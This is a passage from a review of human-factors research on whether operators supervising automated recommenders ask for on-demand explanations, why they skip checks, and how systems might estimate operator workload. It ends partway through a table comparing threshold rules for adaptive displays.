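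In their discussion, Tatasciore and colleagues call the difference in trust the "only statistically reliable effect" of on-demand transparency. This omits their finding, in both experiments, that students accepted correct advice more often with the on-demand display than with the sparse one. However, they judge accuracy mainly by sensitivity, and on that measure the on-demand display was no better than either fixed display.

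The trust result is also weak evidence in favour of choice. Compared with the sparse display, students trusted the Recommender 0.24 standard deviations more with the on-demand display (*p* = 0.03) and 0.21 more with the permanent full display (*p* = 0.051). The two effects are nearly the same size, although only the first is significant at the conventional 0.05 level, so the students may have liked having the explanation available and cared little whether they or the system had put it on the screen.

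A rough calculation suggests that the full display was no more helpful when students chose to see it. If it helps equally whether or not they ask for it, on-demand students in the first experiment, who saw it on 39 per cent of missions, should have accepted about 90 per cent of correct advice. They accepted 91 per cent, well within the margin of error. In the second experiment, on-demand students asked for it on 43 per cent of missions, and their gain in hit rate over the sparse display was a little over half the gain from the permanent full display. The calculation ignores students' tendency to ask on harder missions, where an explanation may help more or less. But if asking had made them read much more closely, we would expect to see an effect on how much wrong advice they rejected, and there was none.

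The students may have asked for the graphs and then barely looked at them. A click shows that the graphs appeared on screen, not that anyone compared them with the map. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which many participants, to the researchers' surprise, spent little time on unrequested explanations that came with a system's advice. Tatasciore and colleagues did not track where their students looked, and they recommend eye-tracking for future work. Without it, a request rate of around 40 per cent is hard to call low, because students may have read the full display on fewer than 40 per cent of missions even when it was always on screen.

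### How far to trust the null result

In the first experiment, even the permanent full display did not improve sensitivity, so on-demand transparency was unlikely to do so. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that the six-second preview gave students a head start that made the graphs less useful. The random mixing of displays may also have kept students from developing a consistent way of reading the full one. These explanations apply less well to the second experiment, which had neither feature. The overall test for sensitivity narrowly missed significance there too (*p* = 0.07), but in the pooled analysis the full display's advantage over the sparse one in that experiment was reliably above zero. The explanation could therefore improve sensitivity, but students who could request it showed no measurable improvement.

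Both experiments could still have missed a small benefit. The researchers chose a minimum sample of 73 to detect an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, the size of the difference between sparse and full displays in their earlier work. The difference between choosing the full display and simply having it is likely to be smaller. With 88 people, such a comparison has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations and will usually miss one half that size. The correct rejection rate, which matters most for supervision, is also the noisiest measure, because it rests on few cases. The Recommender was wrong on a fifth of missions, so each student met only about ten wrong recommendations per display, and rejecting one more of them raised that student's rate by about ten percentage points.

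Lack of practice is another possible explanation, since even the permanent full display helped only in the last block. Students who had the on-demand display in that block did no better than those who had either fixed display, but each group had only about 30 students. On-demand users also get less practice. A student who asks for the graphs on 43 per cent of 50 missions sees them about 21 times, less than half as often as a student with the permanent full display, and has to learn when to open them as well as how to read them. An operator with months on the job might do much better at both.

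Asking for the reasoning also had almost no drawbacks. In a real control room, extra information might clutter the screen or take time to load. Tatasciore and colleagues left out both problems because students in a pilot study had been more reluctant to ask than expected, and the researchers did not want to discourage requests further. The request rates are therefore probably higher than they would be if each request meant a wait. But the experiments also removed one of the main reasons for hiding information, since the full display did not get in the way of anything else. An on-demand display is most likely to help when other tasks compete for the operator's screen and time, and these students had only one mission at a time.

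The participants were also students, and the recommender was usually right. Tatasciore and colleagues think that experts may choose differently and that people would ask more often if the advice were less reliable. Both are plausible, but neither has much bearing on whether asking improves decisions.

In a short summary of their paper for practitioners, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Tatasciore and colleagues conclude that letting operators choose "does not enhance accuracy compared to providing a fixed transparency setting". A designer could read the same results more favourably, because students went without the full display on roughly 60 per cent of missions and lost no reliable amount of accuracy or time. That would matter in a crowded cockpit, where Vogl and colleagues recommended on-demand transparency without having tested it. Even so, students in the second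 experiment seem to have been better at accepting correct advice with the permanent full display, though the difference fell just short of significance. The experiments therefore give no accuracy-based reason to prefer a button to a permanent display, and only moderate assurance that the button is harmless.

### Drivers who could ask why

Request rates can be far lower when people have less time. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) put 30 drivers in a simulator with a car that drove itself most of the time but sometimes asked them to take over, for instance because of fog or roadworks. A small humanoid robot in the car spoke the messages. On one drive, it gave the reasons with each instruction or warning. On the other, it left the reasons out, and the driver could say "more information" up to twice per event to hear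 them.

Nine of the 30 drivers never asked, and only three asked about all five events. Drivers disengaged the automation on average between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds after the end of a takeover message, which leaves hardly any time for a spoken question and answer. Several said that having to ask for information under time pressure could be dangerous. They rated the on-demand robot as requiring more effort, although their overall workload did not differ, and 18 of the 30 preferred the robot that explained everything at once. The 12 who preferred the on-demand robot found it concise and less distracting.

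Taylor and colleagues also report that drivers' trust was apparently better calibrated when the robot waited to be asked. For half the drivers, a third of the robot's information was false. These drivers complied with fewer takeover requests than the others did, but only when the robot waited to be asked. Taylor and colleagues infer that the full explanations led drivers to trust an unreliable robot. The evidence for this is thin, because drivers ignored only nine of some 240 takeover requests in the whole experiment. The car also issued these requests when its automation had reached its limits, so drivers needed to take over even if the robot's description was wrong. A driver who ignored a request because of a wrong description was therefore not catching an error in the way that a student who rejects Plan A is.

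The on-demand drive always came second, because the researchers wanted drivers to know what kind of information they could ask for. By then the drivers had heard a full set of explanations, and some had found them obvious. That may have lowered the number of requests. Any differences between the two robots could also be due to the order of the drives.

The four sets of request rates come from quite different situations.

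| Study | Users | What they saw or heard without asking | How often they asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vered and colleagues | Students choosing between plans | The agent's plans | 68% of trials |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, experiment 1 | Students choosing a vehicle | Sparse display, chosen before the advice appeared | 39% of missions; 12 of 73 never asked |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, experiment 2 | Students choosing a vehicle | Advice and sparse display | 43% of missions; 21 of 88 never asked |
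| Taylor and colleagues | Drivers in a simulator | A spoken warning or instruction | 9 of 30 never asked; 3 asked about every event |

How much the operators needed the reasoning probably explains part of the difference. Vered and colleagues built scenarios that students could not easily solve alone. The students in the vehicle task had practised solving it by hand, and the sparse display already showed them the Recommender's weights. The drivers could often see the fog for themselves.

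### Why people leave the button alone

Interviews give some idea of why people skip explanations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), experts worked with an agent that made decisions about patients. Two of them found the pace uncomfortably high and seldom read the explanations. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Five others found the explanations fairly useful. Two of them read explanations only when they disagreed with the agent, and the other three read them out of general curiosity.

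*Explainable recommendation* (2021) sorts people's reasons for skipping explanations into five groups: they lack curiosity, feel that reading would get in the way of the task, think the explanation will repeat what they know, find it too complex, or miss the context that would make it useful. One participant skipped an explanation because she expected it to add nothing new. Operators can't know whether an explanation will add anything new without opening it, because a plain button looks the same whether the explanation confirms the advice or exposes a mistake.

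A notification could give operators a better reason to ask for an explanation. Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues describe one in the 2018 workshop proceedings, as part of a system that lets a single operator supervise more than a dozen vehicles. When new intelligence arrives and a vehicle may need a different task, the system notifies the operator that an explanation is ready, and a virtual narrator can then describe what changed and why. They present the design as a demonstration and report no experiment comparing it with a plain button or a permanent display.

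Evidence from other settings is too sparse to change the overall conclusion much. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, a study from Delft University of Technology, compared on-demand visual explanations with a baseline and found no significant difference in trust or in satisfaction with the explanations. Researchers have also begun to study who uses on-demand explanations. Papenkordt (2024), in *Navigating Transparency*, studied them with non-experts. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe preliminary results in which people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from having to ask. If that holds for supervisors, the wide spread among Tatasciore and colleagues' students reflects real differences between people, and a request button would help some operators but leave others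 with a display that always shows little information.

Operators' preferences may be a poor guide to which of these they are. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation To Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) studied a related choice, in which operators set how much of the task the system does for them. The researchers warn engineers that the amount of control operators want is not necessarily the amount they need.

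## Do operators skip information exactly when it matters?

In the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, students asked for the reasoning on 41 per cent of missions on average. Whether that was enough depends on which missions they picked. Reading the reasoning can prevent a mistake only when the recommendation is wrong and the operator would otherwise have accepted it, and operators can't know in advance which missions those are. They can see how hard or urgent a mission looks, but a recommender may overlook rain on an easy mission as well as on a hard one. Operators who use a mission's apparent difficulty or urgency to decide when to ask may therefore miss the errors.

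Explanations of correct advice also help, by getting people to accept it, but catching errors is the main reason to have a supervisor.

### One request rate, several outcomes

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator handles 100 missions, the recommender is wrong on 20 of them, and the operator opens its reasoning on 41. Suppose the operator rejects half of the wrong advice with the sparse display and 80 per cent of it with the reasoning open. The number of errors the operator catches then depends on how many of the 20 missions with wrong advice are among the 41.

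| How requests relate to errors | Wrong recommendations opened (of 20) | Correct recommendations opened (of 80) | Wrong recommendations caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow them closely | 18 | 23 | 15.4 |
| Follow them weakly | 12 | 29 | 13.6 |
| Fall at random | 8 | 33 | 12.4 |
| Run against them | 4 | 37 | 11.2 |

An operator who asks at random sees the reasoning for about 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations and judges the other 12 without it. An operator who sees the reasoning for *k* of the 20 catches 10 + 0.3*k* on average. That average is 10 for someone who never asks and 16 for someone who reads a permanent full display just as carefully. The request rate is 41 per cent in every row, so the rate alone can't show whether skipping does harm.

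The gain of 0.3 matters as much as *k*. In the pooled analysis of the vehicle task, the full display did not lead people to reject more wrong advice, which would put the gain near zero and make every row of the table about 10. Students may therefore have missed few extra errors by skipping the graphs, whichever missions they skipped them on. Skipping is a more serious concern where the hidden information would clearly expose a mistake.

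### Why requests might miss the errors

Reading takes effort, and people tend to avoid effort when a shortcut will do. The psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor called them "cognitive misers" for this reason in 1984. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a similar tendency among engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The system ran by itself but occasionally broke down, and an automated aid diagnosed each fault. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, 93.1 per cent when they needed three or four, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded.

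Even a slight increase in the effort needed to get information can change what people do. Gray, Sims and colleagues argue in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (2006) that over periods of about a third of a second to three seconds, people choose whichever steps save the most time. If recalling something is quicker than looking it up, they will tend to rely on memory, even when it is less reliable than the display. They cite a 2004 experiment by Gray and Fu in which people programmed a simulated video recorder. One group could always see the programme details below the recorder. Another had to move the mouse to a grey box and click to see each detail. A third group also had the boxes but had memorised the details first, and could recall one in an estimated 100 to 300 milliseconds. The more effort it took to get at the information, the more errors people made and the more attempts they needed.

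Not everyone agrees that people are trying to save time. In 1995 Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz had people copy a pattern of coloured blocks that stayed in view. People usually looked at the pattern twice for each block, once for its colour and once for its position. This took 3 seconds, while memorising both in one glance took 1.5. Ballard and colleagues concluded that people prefer looking to remembering even when looking is slower. Gray and colleagues object that people used the quicker method only near the end of each pattern, when they might already have learned the pattern. Their own three experiments, with the windows covered by grey boxes, favoured the explanation based on time. The disagreement matters for a request button because people who wanted to rely less on memory would click freely, whereas people who wanted to save time might not. In the vehicle task the click itself took almost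 no time or effort, so most of the burden was reading what it brought up.

A broader account of attention is the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. It treats the pull of any place on a display as a weighted sum:

attraction = *s* · salience − *f* · effort + *x* · expectancy + *v* · value

Salience is how much a place stands out, and effort grows with the distance the eyes have to move to reach it. Expectancy reflects how often something changes there. Value is the importance of the task multiplied by how relevant the information there is to it. *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology* (Wickens, Goh and colleagues, 2003) fitted an expected-value model of this kind to the eye movements of 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The model accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in where they looked, and for 90 per cent in a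 second experiment.

A plain request button scores poorly on most of these terms. It doesn't stand out or change, and pressing it means more reading. If the system is usually right, the operator also expects to find nothing new. Value is the only term that gives the operator a reason to click, and only if they recognise that a mistake would be serious. The model describes eye movements, so applying it to clicks is an extrapolation. Still, it suggests that people will ask least often about the most reliable systems.

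Good evidence shows that people miss what they don't expect. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which pilots faced unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. The pilots missed 32 per cent of them. Among events visible through the window, they missed 50 per cent of those that came as a complete surprise and 23 per cent of those that followed an earlier failure in the same experiment. More of the studies with complete surprises used a display that draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit, which may explain part of that gap.

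People can also follow advice instead of checking. Mosier and Skitka named this tendency automation bias in 1996 and described it as using an aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it when it gave a wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly by hand. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. An operator who doesn't open the explanation is closer to the weak form.

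On-demand transparency also assumes that people know when they need help. Tatasciore and colleagues doubt this, citing John Flavell's 1979 work on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They suggest that students may have misjudged how hard a mission was or how well they could handle it, although they didn't test this. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, three students who had followed a wrong diagnosis told the researchers that the nitrogen flow they had checked was normal, when it was much lower than normal. Operators who believe that a check found nothing wrong have no reason to ask for more information.

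Time pressure could make this worse. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) review work suggesting that hurried people attend mainly to the most noticeable cues and combine information less systematically. They cite Ariely and Zakay (2001) on the shift towards speed and rules of thumb. They also suggest that a deadline may lower the threshold of evidence at which a person decides, drawing on models by Brown and Heathcote (2008). In 2009 Wickens and colleagues used an extended SEEV model of visual attention to estimate how often a pilot monitoring a traffic display would miss a surprising event outside. The estimate rose from 52 to 83 per cent when they narrowed the model's field of view to represent the demands of an engine failure. Both figures are simulation results and depend on the model's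 assumptions about how narrowed attention works.

### What prompted the students to ask

In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 57 students asked for the reasoning on some missions but not others. The missions on which they asked had an average difficulty rating of 5.54 out of 10, against 3.86 for the rest, a large difference (*d* = 1.03). The second experiment collected no difficulty ratings, but 63 per cent of the students who had asked at least once said afterwards that they had based the decision on difficulty. They mentioned missions where several conditions affected the vehicles, or where the weights made the choice harder.

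The requests therefore depended strongly on difficulty, but they may still have been random with respect to errors. Students in the first experiment rated and chose before they saw the advice, so nothing odd in it could have prompted their requests. If the recommender is wrong as often on easy missions as on hard ones, an operator who asks about the hard ones will still open only about 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations in the example. Asking about hard missions would still be sensible, because an operator is less likely to catch an error unaided on those missions. In the formula, *k* would stay at about 8 while the gain from each request rose above 0.3.

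The students in the spacecraft simulation seem to have done the opposite, since their checks became less complete as the faults became more complex. The effort of checking may explain the difference. On any vehicle mission, one choice brought up all the graphs, whereas checking a complex spacecraft fault took more clicks and some active testing. Difficulty can make people want more information and also make that information harder to get, and a designer controls only the second effect.

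Risk affected how often students asked for the reasoning less than Tatasciore and colleagues expected. In the first experiment, the screen labelled each mission as low or high risk, and students knew that a wrong choice on a high-risk mission would cost them more of their bonus. They asked for the reasoning on 37 per cent of low-risk missions and 40 per cent of high-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). A large effect of risk is therefore unlikely, but an effect of a few percentage points is possible.

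Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) found that risk did matter in a similar vehicle task with the same kind of bonus scheme. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. On high-risk missions they used it more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported higher workload. Participants with a more transparent display used the calculator less than those with a sparser one, and their decisions were no more accurate.

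Tatasciore and colleagues thought it unlikely that their students had simply not felt the risk, because the same incentive had worked for Loft and colleagues. A better explanation may be that the two experiments offered different kinds of check. A calculator lets people test a recommendation they have already seen, whereas the students had to choose a display before any recommendation appeared. The graphs also show the Recommender's own working, which may contain the mistake. People with more at stake might reasonably prefer an independent check, but this is a guess because neither experiment offered both kinds.

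None of this shows that the students asked too rarely. Tatasciore and colleagues call them "relatively hesitant" to ask, but decline to conclude that they should have asked more. Comparing students' accuracy on missions where they did and didn't ask would not settle the question, because they asked about the missions they found hard, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway. Seeing the reasoning could help on every one of those missions and still appear to make students less accurate. Students also varied so much in how often they asked that the comparison would partly be between different people.

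Researchers could show harmful skipping by finding that people asked for the reasoning less often on missions where it would have corrected a bad decision. The second vehicle experiment could partly test for this because its designers rotated the same three sets of 50 missions among the displays, so about 30 students saw each mission with the sparse display, about 30 with the full display and about 30 with a choice. Comparing the two fixed displays would show how much the full one helped on each mission, and requests from the students with a choice would show whether people asked for it there. Estimates for single missions would be rough, but researchers could pool the 30 missions on which the advice was wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues report requests by difficulty and risk, but not by whether the advice was right.

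### Checks that people left undone

The spacecraft simulation offers more direct evidence, because supervisors have to click to see each reading and the computer records every click. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 engineering students on an earlier version. They had warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should check it. The aid diagnosed 11 of the first 13 faults correctly, failed to report the other two, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

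Over the first nine faults, students opened an average of 60 per cent of the readings relevant to the diagnosis. When the wrong diagnosis came, 74 per cent of them followed it, and four-fifths of those had not opened all the relevant readings. Students who caught the error had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it.

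Leaving information closed seems to have hurt these students, but they may not have skipped it more often when the aid was wrong. They checked too little throughout, which made them likely to miss an error when one came. Each person saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether anyone checked more or less when the aid was wrong. The students who checked thoroughly may also have understood the system better, which would have helped them regardless of what they opened.

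Nothing on the screen prompted students to check for the two faults that the aid failed to report. Half the students had met such silent failures in training, and the others had only heard that they were possible. Of the students with that experience, 18 per cent missed the first fault, compared with 80 per cent of the others. By the second fault, every student had met at least one silent failure, and the figures were 18 and 22 per cent. Experience of silent failures did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though, so they seem to have learned to distrust only one function of the aid.

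Manzey and colleagues looked more closely in 2012 and found that incomplete checking explained fewer of the errors. Of the 18 students in their first experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had failed to check something necessary. The other 11 had opened all the information they needed to recognize that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error had not opened noticeably more, but they spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

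In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the final decision and asked the 88 new students what they had seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not finished checking it, and four had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they showed, a pattern Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one had noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway, which is the strong form of automation bias.

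Of the 29 students who followed wrong advice in these two experiments, 13 had checked incompletely and 16 had checked completely. The contrast with the 2008 study may be partly due to a stricter definition of an incomplete check, since the later experiments counted only the strictly necessary readings, while the earlier one counted all the relevant ones. Even so, many of these errors would have remained if every student had opened every reading.

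Expecting errors also made a difference in the second experiment. Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, 9 followed one at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one at the start. Among students who worked with the aid for the full two hours, those who had seen the early error completed 97.4 per cent of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others.

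All these participants were students, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that experts as well as novices monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent this. It is less clear how far the results apply to explanations. The spacecraft's readings came from the equipment itself and plainly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, while a recommender's explanation of its own reasoning may repeat its mistake. Skipping the readings is therefore likely to do more harm than skipping the explanation.

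### When time is short

Two versions of the spacecraft simulation suggest that people check less when checking delays them. In 2002 Lorenz and colleagues tested an aid that carried out its own repair plan unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval. Participants with this aid spent more time checking diagnoses than those whose aid only recommended actions. Ten years later, Manzey and colleagues tested several aids, the most automated of which acted as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students with this aid spent less time checking than those whose aid gave only a diagnosis, and took an average of 21 seconds to order the correct repair, compared with 28. People may have checked more when they had to wait anyway, and less when a quick click let them move on. But Manzey and colleagues caution that strong practice effects and the difference in timing make the 2002 result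 hard to interpret.

Time pressure can make people ask for more help. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) studied planners who matched missiles to missions and could call on automation for help. When the researchers tightened the timing towards the end, the planners called on it significantly more often, with no reliable change in their strategy. The automation did some of their work, whereas an explanation gives an operator something extra to read. Time pressure could therefore increase requests for automation but reduce requests for explanations.

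Other experiments show what people decide under time pressure but not what information they looked at beforehand. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people comparing faces relied more on the automation when they had less time. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Someone who agrees with the automation more often under time pressure may have opened less information, read it less carefully or deliberately deferred. Deferring can be the right choice if the system is more accurate than a person with four seconds to look.

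Taylor and colleagues' driving simulator study, in which nearly a third of drivers never asked for an explanation, comes closest to showing that people skip explanations because they are in a hurry. But the study had no slower drive for comparison, so those drivers may have stayed silent because they could already see the reason.

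## How can a system tell that an operator is overloaded?

If hurried operators don't ask for explanations, a system could look for signs of overload and change the display without a request. It would repeatedly measure something about the operator or the task, estimate workload from the measurement, compare the estimate with a threshold, and change the display if necessary. Vogl and colleagues describe a loop like this for adaptive automation, where the last step is to hand over a task. For displays, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, 2025) propose short summaries when the operator's load is high and more detail when it is low, but they have not tested the idea.

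The estimate is the difficult part. Every available measurement also changes for reasons unrelated to workload, and some change because the display did.

### Pupils, heartbeats and brain activity

A camera films the eye (at 150 frames a second in the Army study), and software calculates the pupil's diameter. Researchers usually convert this to a percentage change from a resting baseline, since people's pupils differ in size. Pupils start to widen within about a second of an increase in mental effort. Aygun and Scheutz (2026), in *Comprehensive Modeling and Evaluation of Workload in Driving Simulation*, show a recording in which one driver's pupils widened clearly during braking events and slightly when the driver had to respond to a brief signal. They caution that light, emotion and fatigue also affect pupil size.

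Light complicates adaptive transparency because adding or removing a panel changes how much light reaches the eye. Vogl and colleagues recorded half of each aviator's resting baseline with the panel on screen and half without it. A display with many versions would need a baseline for each, or the system could misread a change in the display as a change in the operator.

Electrodes on the chest detect each heartbeat, and software measures the intervals between beats. Mental effort tends to raise heart rate and make the intervals vary less. A common measure of this variability, used in the Army study, compares slow rhythms in the intervals with faster ones. Each slow cycle lasts roughly 7 to 25 seconds, so the measure needs more than a few seconds of data and suits long stretches of work better than sudden emergencies. Physical effort, stress and caffeine also affect the heart. The Army aviators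 had gone without caffeine for 16 hours, which few working pilots would do.

Differences between people can be larger than the effect of the task. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Workload Classification*, Booth, Mehmood and Zeinali (2026) found that average heart rate was 104.7 beats per minute between blocks of mental arithmetic and 113.3 during them, but two participants averaged 146 and 148. A system that treated anything above 120 as overload would have flagged those two almost constantly.

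Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Booth and colleagues used 19 electrodes, each sampled 250 times a second. Their software measured signal strength in several frequency bands. A classifier trained on labelled examples then turned 153 such features into a difficulty level, using three or six seconds of data for each estimate. Blinks and muscle movements also produce electrical signals, and Vogl and colleagues note that laboratories don't reproduce the motion that disturbs recordings in the field.

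### What the operator does

Response times and missed actions require no sensors on the body. The Army's test software, which Vogl and colleagues described in 2024, scores each response to a warning light as

score = 100 × (time limit − response time) / time limit

With a five-second limit, an operator who responds in two seconds scores 60, and one who responds in four scores 20. If performance on a task falls below a threshold, the software can take over the task until performance stabilises.

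These scores update with every response, but they may reveal overload too late. *One size does not fit all* (Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge, 2025) points out that performance can stay level while workload changes, because people can compensate for a harder task by trying harder. Supervisors also act less often than pilots, and one who approves a proposal every few minutes provides little to measure.

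A slow response is ambiguous, which matters especially for adaptive transparency because a system that mistook careful reading for overload would remove an explanation the operator is using. Gaze provides a more continuous record, but a long look at a graph could mean confusion, careful checking or that something there has changed.

### Adding up the tasks

The third approach calculates load from the tasks in progress, without measuring the operator. US Army researchers do this with IMPRINT (the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), which Mitchell and Samms describe in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*. An analyst breaks a job into tasks and rates how much each one demands of seven resources: vision, hearing, thinking, fine movement, gross movement, touch and speech. Whenever a new task starts, the program combines the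 demands of everything the person is doing into one score. The method is based on the theory that each resource is limited, and the score can also account for interference between simultaneous tasks.

Aygun and Scheutz give a worked example of a simpler method that rates demand on four scales: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor. They rate following a car that is about to brake at 4.4 + 0 + 4.6 + 4.6 = 13.6, and listening to a question that needs an explanation at 0 + 6 + 4.6 + 0 = 10.6. These ratings add up to 24.2, but Aygun and Scheutz rate the combination at 21.8 because they give it a single cognitive score of 6.8 instead of adding the two cognitive scores. They also give ordinary driving a visual demand of zero. The totals depend on an analyst's judgement, so they are less precise than they look.

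Vogl and colleagues used IMPRINT to build the workload model for their flight simulation, scoring all 192 combinations of tasks in advance. During a session, the software looked up the score for whatever the aviator was doing. It could then plot workload over the past 10 seconds and project it 5 seconds ahead.

The projection was possible because the session's script already listed the coming events. Software in a real aircraft would have to predict them, and its projection would not include unexpected events, which are perhaps the most likely cause of overload.

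The researchers used this calculation instead of physiological sensing because they considered it "technically infeasible" at present to turn raw, noisy body signals into something a system could act on. They also wanted to study how automation should hand over tasks without waiting for better sensors. Their experiment therefore tested how aviators responded to adaptation based on a calculated score, but it did not test whether the score was right for each aviator.

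*Assessing Cognitive Workload Prediction Models Using a Continuous Subjective Approach* (Rowan, 2024) compared IMPRINT's workload predictions with people's own ratings. Forty participants worked for 20 minutes in NASA's version of the simulation and rated their workload every minute as a percentage of their maximum. Predictions and ratings both rose when there were more events and fell when software took over the tracking task.

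The sizes of these changes matched less well. Automating the tracking task cut the average predicted score by more than half, from about 41 to 18, but it cut people's ratings by only about a quarter, from 51 to 37. The scales differ, so this comparison is rough. The gap may be partly due to people monitoring the automated task. Rowan acknowledges that the models left out fatigue and the effort of sustained attention, a serious omission for supervisors, whose work is largely watching automation.

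A task model responds immediately and isn't affected by light or caffeine. But it gives a novice and an expert the same workload score, and it doesn't change a person's score between the start and end of a night shift if the tasks are the same.

### Accuracy on new people and new tasks

The review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* cites a study that classified workload from EEG in live flight with 91.67 per cent accuracy. The review also warns that such figures can be misleadingly high when samples are small, training and test data overlap, or tests use only two workload levels.

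Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge trained classifiers on heart and pupil data from three members of the research team, who each provided 6.8 to 10.8 hours of recordings. The classifiers separated low from high task demand with 70.5 per cent accuracy, and low from high self-rated workload with 80.4 per cent. The task-demand test left out the middle four of the ten difficulty levels, which a working display would also have to handle. Models fitted to one person were on average 13 per cent more accurate than models fitted to all three, which suggests that a system would need to be calibrated for each operator.

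It is harder to classify the workload of someone whose data the system has never seen. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers at each workload level, so guessing between two levels gives 0.5. Booth and colleagues' best balanced accuracy rose from 0.635 to 0.718 when they cut each six-second recording into overlapping three-second pieces. Across their tests, though, this helped mainly when the classifier had already seen data from the same people.

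*Synheart Capacity* (2026) describes a system that classifies stress and effort from wearable sensors. In a study of 21 participants, its balanced accuracy on people it had not been trained on averaged 0.711, with a standard deviation of 0.135. If the scores follow a bell curve, the system would score below 0.58 for about one person in six, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) studied 72 people and found that task performance alone gave 51.3 per cent accuracy on new participants. Adding facial movement raised this only to 52.9 per cent. Methods are improving, though. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) tested an EEG method on new participants in three datasets, one of them from air traffic controllers. The method beat earlier ones by an average of 5.15 per cent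 on macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Detecting overload in a new task is harder still. *REVELIO* (2025) found that pupil size indicated load better than heart signals did in memory tasks and games. In driving, heart signals, eye movements and facial expressions all did better than pupil size. A designer therefore can't assume that the best sensor in a laboratory memory test will also be best in a cockpit.

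*Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, a 2025 review, reports that accuracy typically falls sharply when researchers train a model on one task and test it on another. One exception reached 89 per cent accuracy across a memory task and an arithmetic task, but the arithmetic also relied on memory, and participants rated both tasks about equally demanding. *A survey of machine learning for estimating workload* found that researchers often test models on new people but rarely on new tasks.

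Some apparent successes do not come from tests on new tasks. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* (2026) interprets its accuracy of more than 70 per cent for arithmetic and finger tapping combined as evidence that the method can generalise, but the training data included both tasks.

Data about the task may be more useful than data about the body. In *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* (2025), professional helicopter pilots flew realistic simulated missions, and a model estimated their workload from both kinds of data. Its area under the curve was 0.836, meaning it would rank a random high-workload moment above a random low-workload one about 84 per cent of the time. Task data predicted workload better than data about the body did. This somewhat supports the Army laboratory's decision to calculate load from tasks, at least in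 a simulator, where software can record everything the pilot has to deal with.

### Why one threshold makes a display flicker

Even with a good estimate of workload, someone has to set the threshold for overload. Mitchell and Samms report no consensus on where it should be, and Army modellers had used IMPRINT thresholds of 60, 40 and 7 in different projects. In their example, a tank driver's workload peaks at 200 and the loader's at 60, so a threshold of 40 would mark both as overloaded. In a 2009 analysis, the modellers set a separate threshold for each crew member in each part of the mission, using scores from a model of the existing tank. This method can show whether crew workload is higher in a new design than in the existing tank, but not whether the crew could cope with the existing tank.

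Suppose a system hides the Recommender's reasoning whenever the operator's estimated load is above 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table below uses made-up readings, five seconds apart, to compare this rule with two others. The first hides the reasoning at 75 or above and restores it only at 60 or below. The second keeps the single threshold of 70 but makes a change only after two readings in a row on the other side of the threshold.

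| Seconds | Estimated load | One threshold (70) | Two thresholds (75 and 60) | One threshold with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| 5 | 71 | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
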